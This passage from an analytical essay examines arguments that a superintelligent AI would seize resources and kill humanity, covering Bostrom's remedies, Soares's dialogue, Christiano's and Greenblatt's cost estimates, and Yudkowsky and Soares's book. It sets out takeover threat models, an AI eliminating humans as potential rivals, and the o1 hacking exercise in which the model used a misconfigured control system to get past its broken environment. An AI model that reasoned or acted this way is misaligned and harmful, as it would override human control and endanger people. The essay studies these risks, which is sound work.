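One remedy is to have the AI settle for "good enough", and Bostrom considered two versions of this in the book. In the first, the goal is a range, say between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips. The AI would still have reason to seek unlimited resources, because it can doubt whether the count is in the range and keep checking. In the second, the AI stops looking for plans as soon as it finds one with, say, a 95 percent chance of success. Bostrom replied that this AI might still seek unlimited resources, since the first plan it thinks of could be one that uses every resource in reach. That is a fair objection to calling the design safe, but the original inference that the AI must seek unlimited resources no longer holds.

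A penalty for using resources blocks the inference if the penalty is part of what the AI cares about. Suppose each check halves the AI's remaining doubt and lowers its utility by 0.000001. The first check adds 0.00005 to its expected utility before the penalty. The sixth adds about 0.0000016, which still exceeds the penalty, but the seventh adds only about 0.0000008, so the AI stops after six. Bostrom included this exception in his 2012 footnote, which says that the agent could pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". The designers would still have to measure resource use properly. If the AI were penalized only for electricity on its own meter, it could build a second machine connected to another meter.

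A limit on side effects would work too, and Bostrom conceded in the book that an AI might stop if its goal penalised plans with very wide effects on the world. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposed asking for ten paperclips "without killing people" or otherwise preventing the world from going on as usual. The commenter argued that anyone who can specify paperclips to an AI should be able to specify that as well. But a paperclip is much easier to define than the world going on as usual, since everything an AI does changes the world somehow. A crude measure, such as the mass of matter a plan moves, would rule out dismantling the Earth but might not rule out releasing a virus.

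The post suggests giving the AI a short time horizon. An AI that cares only about what happens before Friday has no reason to start a project that takes a year, although a short horizon helps less if the AI can do in a week what Yudkowsky imagined.

Bostrom did not claim that no remedy could work. His general reply was that it is much easier to convince yourself you have found a solution than to actually find one, which is a good reason for caution about any particular design. But infrastructure profusion follows from some ways of building a powerful AI and not from others, so the ten-paperclip example cannot show that every limited goal is dangerous.

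### The Riemann hypothesis after November 2026

Bostrom's other example of infrastructure profusion was the one Yudkowsky had analysed in 2001, an AI that turns the solar system into computronium to settle the Riemann hypothesis. The problem was still open when both men wrote. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

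Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge guided the search to a promising setting, and then Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins on 6 October, with a result OpenAI announced, and ends on 16 November. Anthropic had not released the model, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* Grey Enlightenment (2026), in the blog post *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan*, points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing the model used. Checking the proof took little computing. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent program checked all of it in about 28 minutes, using 80 parallel threads.

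Existing computers were enough, whatever the undisclosed figure is. This removes one reason to find Bostrom's example persuasive, which was that the problem seemed hard enough to need a solar system. But an AI could not have known beforehand that existing computers would be enough. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution in about 2035. An AI deciding how much computing power to gather before it began would have had reason to gather a great deal, if doing so had no downside.

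Once there is a proof, the example becomes another case of the ten paperclips. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. They then declared "full confidence" and looked forward to explaining the new ideas. An agent whose only final goal was a correct answer would have nothing else to pursue, and could keep checking for as long as checking had no downside. The events of November don't show what such an agent would do, because Claude was helping a mathematician and had no power to rearrange the solar system.

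Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, addressed how soon an AI might have that power. He wrote that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that the leap in mathematics will soon carry over to AI research. But he is reassured that superhuman research came before AI that can act on its own throughout the real world. He attributes this order to coincidence, since the companies are also training their models to act that way.

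## What Soares's post adds, and the dispute over the cost of sparing humans

Soares had answered the same doubts about the argument aloud so often that he collected his replies in a post, *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). The post is a dialogue with a sceptic, and he introduced it by saying that none of it was "particularly new". Its opening repeats earlier arguments. He quotes the line about atoms and adds Omohundro's motive, that more energy would let an AI do whatever it was going to do anyway "better or faster". The sceptic then raises doubts that the earlier texts had addressed only briefly.

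### The sceptic's questions

Soares argues that an AI wouldn't limit itself to mining asteroids, even though the Earth holds very little energy compared with the rest of the universe, because it would also want the Sun. If it enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that catches all the sunlight, the Earth would freeze and everyone would die, even if the AI had no use for human bodies.

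One commenter doubted that the solar system contains enough material for such a sphere, but Mercury, Venus and Mars together have enough mass for a shell two to three centimetres thick at Mercury's distance from the Sun. It is much less clear how soon anyone could build it. The research group Epoch AI (2026) argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that people who discuss Dyson spheres should think harder about what building one would take.

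However, the argument also works without the sphere. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who commented at length on Soares's post, thought it more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate. Rough arithmetic supports this. The world uses about 1.8 × 10¹³ watts, and the Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If energy use doubled thirteen times, with the extra coming from nuclear fusion, the waste heat would exceed the absorbed sunlight and warm the planet by roughly 50 degrees Celsius, before counting any feedbacks.

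In his other answer about asteroids, Soares repeats what he and Benson-Tilsen argued in 2016, that an AI can harvest the biosphere as well as everything else, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect.

Soares then gives a reason for an AI to kill us that doesn't depend on its wanting our resources. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might threaten the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching people closely enough to prevent this. Bostrom had called humans potential threats in his footnote, without saying what they might do. Soares's reason could apply even to an AI that wants only ten paperclips, since a rival might want the metal in them.

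But the threat of a rival shrinks as the AI becomes more powerful. One commenter argued that several superintelligent guards for every person would take little energy compared with what people need to stay alive. Another suggested destroying human technology instead of humans, though billions of people depend on that technology for food. The threat is therefore most serious for an AI that has just taken control and isn't yet secure, and much less serious for one that can rearrange matter at will, as premise 1 assumes.

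The sceptic next objects that people haven't killed all the cows. Soares replies that we keep cows because we can't yet turn their matter into anything more useful to us, and that the number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car. He argues that an AI would trade with people only until it could "rearrange your atoms into an even better trading partner", or into a drone that works without payment. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them. Soares agrees that an AI that liked people enough would spare them too, but he thinks nobody knows how to build one, or one that cares about people even a tiny bit.

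### The energy in living things

Soares gave from memory the same ratio as in 2016, about ten days' sunlight for each square metre of biosphere, and warned that he hadn't done the calculation for years. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018) that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Dry living matter is about half carbon, and burning a kilogram of it releases about 18 million joules. The total is therefore

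(5.5 × 10¹⁴ kg ÷ 0.5) × 1.8 × 10⁷ J/kg ≈ 2 × 10²² J

The Earth has about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres of land, and nearly all the biomass is on it, so the biosphere holds about 130 million joules per square metre of land. Sunlight reaches the ground at an average of about 190 watts per square metre, or 16 million joules a day. The biosphere thus holds about eight days of the sunlight that falls on land, close to what Soares remembered. Averaged over the whole Earth, including the oceans, it holds a little over two days of sunlight.

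Compared with the Sun, this is almost nothing. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so it gives off as much energy as all living things contain in about 50 microseconds. The Earth's share of sunlight is tiny as well. With a radius R of 6.4 million metres and a distance D from the Sun of 150 billion metres, the planet intercepts

πR² ÷ 4πD² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the Sun's output, or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that gives human survival no weight would still take a gain this small if it cost nothing else. An AI with any other reason to keep people alive might not.

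### Christiano's objection

Christiano complained that Soares had left out the quantities. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. He thought the main drawback of sparing them would be a delay of perhaps a month, because the AI would have to industrialise more slowly to keep the Earth habitable. The expansion of the universe steadily carries galaxies out of reach, but it takes billions of years to remove most of them, so the AI would lose very little by a month's delay.

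An AI would spare people if it valued their survival more than the resources it would give up by sparing them. Soares's argument is about an AI that places no value on human survival, for which gaining any resources at all is enough reason to kill everyone. Christiano objects that if sparing people takes only a billionth of everything the AI could eventually have, the value it places on them must be extremely close to zero for resources to decide the matter. If it valued them slightly more, it would spare them, and if it slightly disliked them, the dislike would be a stronger reason to kill them than the resources.

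He thought most plausible AIs would have some such preference. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they don't believe in. He also doubted that most minds have simple, coherent preferences. An AI with many messy preferences might well care slightly about the civilisation that made it.

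Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent. He thought the most likely cause was conflict between powerful AIs. A few days' delay hardly matters to an AI with no rivals, but in a war it could make one side lose most of what it hoped to win. He also thought that a weak AI might kill people to win control, and that an AI might kill them because it had particular plans for the Earth or disliked humans. He considered each of these more likely than death from complete indifference.

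Soares replied that he expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would cut short any fight over resources. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but expected it to build an "optimized" imitation of them. Mostly he said that Christiano was answering a different question. He added a sentence at the top of the post saying that it concerned an AI "truly indifferent to humanity", and acknowledged that the case for expecting extinction also needs an argument that AIs will be this indifferent.

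Another commenter thought this clarification overlooked that an AI with no final goal concerning people could still have instrumental reasons to keep them, such as studying them or trading with aliens who value them. If keeping humans alive takes a billionth of the AI's resources, even a small chance of such a trade might justify it. Soares found it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but most people he talked to would count that as death. Later commenters pointed out that some buyers might prefer humans in perfect storage to humans living their own lives.

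### Why a superintelligence might not spare a little sunlight

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (September 2024) answers a cruder version of the cost objection, which holds that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. It begins with the fraction worked out above. An AI that left a hole in a Dyson sphere so that sunlight could reach the Earth would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault can easily afford that, but he won't give it to you unless he wants to.

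This is a good answer to people who rely on the size of the solar system. It doesn't address Christiano's objection that an AI might have a slight preference for sparing people, and that a slight preference would be enough.

Yudkowsky also expanded on Soares's remarks about trade. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes more of the buns, Sylvania makes more of the hot dogs, and they trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours. But the calculation leaves out what Freedonia could gain by taking Sylvania's land instead of trading. If people would use a patch of sunlight to make goods worth 1 to an AI, and the AI could use it to make goods worth 100, the AI does better by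 taking the sunlight than by trading with them.

Even without an attack, trade might not pay people enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but not what anyone gets paid. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but feeding them was no longer always worthwhile.

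Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the AI wanting all the sunlight it can get. He cited a hacking exercise in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden text, the "flag". The program failed to start, but o1 found a misconfigured control system, used it to launch a new copy, and had the copy print the flag. Yudkowsky argued that training AIs on harder and harder problems makes them this persistent, and that companies will keep doing it because persistent AIs are more profitable. The incident is good evidence of persistence, but o1 had a goal it could finish.

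Another of his reasons applies more directly to premise 3. Suppose training leaves an AI with a utility function made of a hundred uncontrolled parts. At least one of them could probably always be satisfied a little better with more energy, and one is enough to make the AI want all of the Sun's energy. This is more persuasive than the paperclip example because it doesn't require the AI to have a single open-ended goal. But with a hundred parts, it is also harder to be sure that none of them gives any weight to keeping people alive, which was Christiano's point about untidy preferences.

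### How much would an AI have to care?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has made the most detailed attempt to put numbers on the dispute. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he accepts that if an AI were indifferent to people, it would kill them, probably through industrial expansion. But he expects sparing people to delay the expansion by less than a month. An AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, then move people into them and carry on expanding. He thinks it might still boil the oceans, because shelters would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth.

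He thought there was about an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to spare people, either because they cared about humans or because they could trade with others who did. He gave a 20 percent chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, since the AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, be racing other AIs, or never get round to such a minor priority. That leaves about a 70 percent chance that AIs would have a slight motive and that it would be enough.

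His overall estimates, which all assume that misaligned AIs have taken over, have changed several times:

| Where Greenblatt gave it | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Comment on Soares's post | 50% chance that over 99% of people die; about 33% that everyone does |
| Later edit to that comment | 40% chance that over half die; 20% that over 99% do |
| September 2025 notes | Half of people die on average; 25% chance of extinction |
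| Later comment on the notes | 35% chance that over half die from industrial expansion; 25% chance of something effectively like extinction |

In the notes, about 15 of the 25 percentage points for extinction come from industrial expansion, the route closest to the indifference argument. The rest come from killing during the takeover and from AIs that want people dead. In his later comment, Greenblatt gave only about a 35 percent chance that AIs would, for their own reasons, care enough about human survival to devote even a ten-billionth of their resources to it. Much of his remaining hope came from trade.

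Some of his readers thought he misunderstood what it means to care slightly. One pointed out that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of his fruit budget on apples. Similarly, a billionth of the reachable galaxies may still be a whole galaxy, and an AI that cares slightly about people may care more about having that galaxy than about sparing them.

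Another reader gave an example in which the AI's choice depends on how many stars it would lose by sparing people. Suppose an AI loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. Killing 8 billion people would lose it as many points as it would gain from 8 million stars, so it would give up the Sun to spare them. But it would kill them if sparing them meant losing a galaxy like ours, which has about 100 billion stars.

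Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI willing to spend a billionth of its resources on people, no matter how much it had. Humans often have preferences of this kind, and he thought that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. A critic answered that such preferences are a peculiarity of human minds and unlikely in a superintelligence, and nobody can yet test which of them is right.

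Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the same month as Greenblatt's notes. According to the book's online resources, its fifth chapter addresses the hopes that AIs will keep humans as trading partners or leave them alone because the universe is big. In an online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect AIs not to care about humans even slightly. But they also consider an AI that spends a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want", and doubt that this would turn out well. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Its other preferences might also lead it to alter people, much as humans who value nature might still want to rid it of parasites.

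These examples give reason to doubt that an AI that cared slightly about people would give them good lives. They are weaker evidence that it would kill everyone, and an AI that edits people to suit its tastes is no longer indifferent to them. Christiano had already objected, in another exchange with Soares, that someone trying to help a weaker species would normally notice if the species thought the help was no better than murder, and would try something else. During that exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to keep people and warp them.

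In public, Yudkowsky and Soares still treat extinction as by far the most likely outcome. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* (2025), they write that an AI would most likely consume the Earth for resources, though they say their book's title does not express complete certainty. Soares was a little more guarded on the *Clearer Thinking* podcast (2025). He said that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

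One reply to Greenblatt predicts a much higher death toll than he does, arguing that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, so either they would stop the AI early or it would set out to exterminate them. Outcomes in which about half of humanity dies would therefore be rare, just as few airliner crashes kill about half the passengers. The reply estimates that an AI takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average. Many of them would die because they were in the way and resisting, which is closer to Bostrom's argument that an AI might see humans as a threat than to Yudkowsky's that it could use our atoms for something else.
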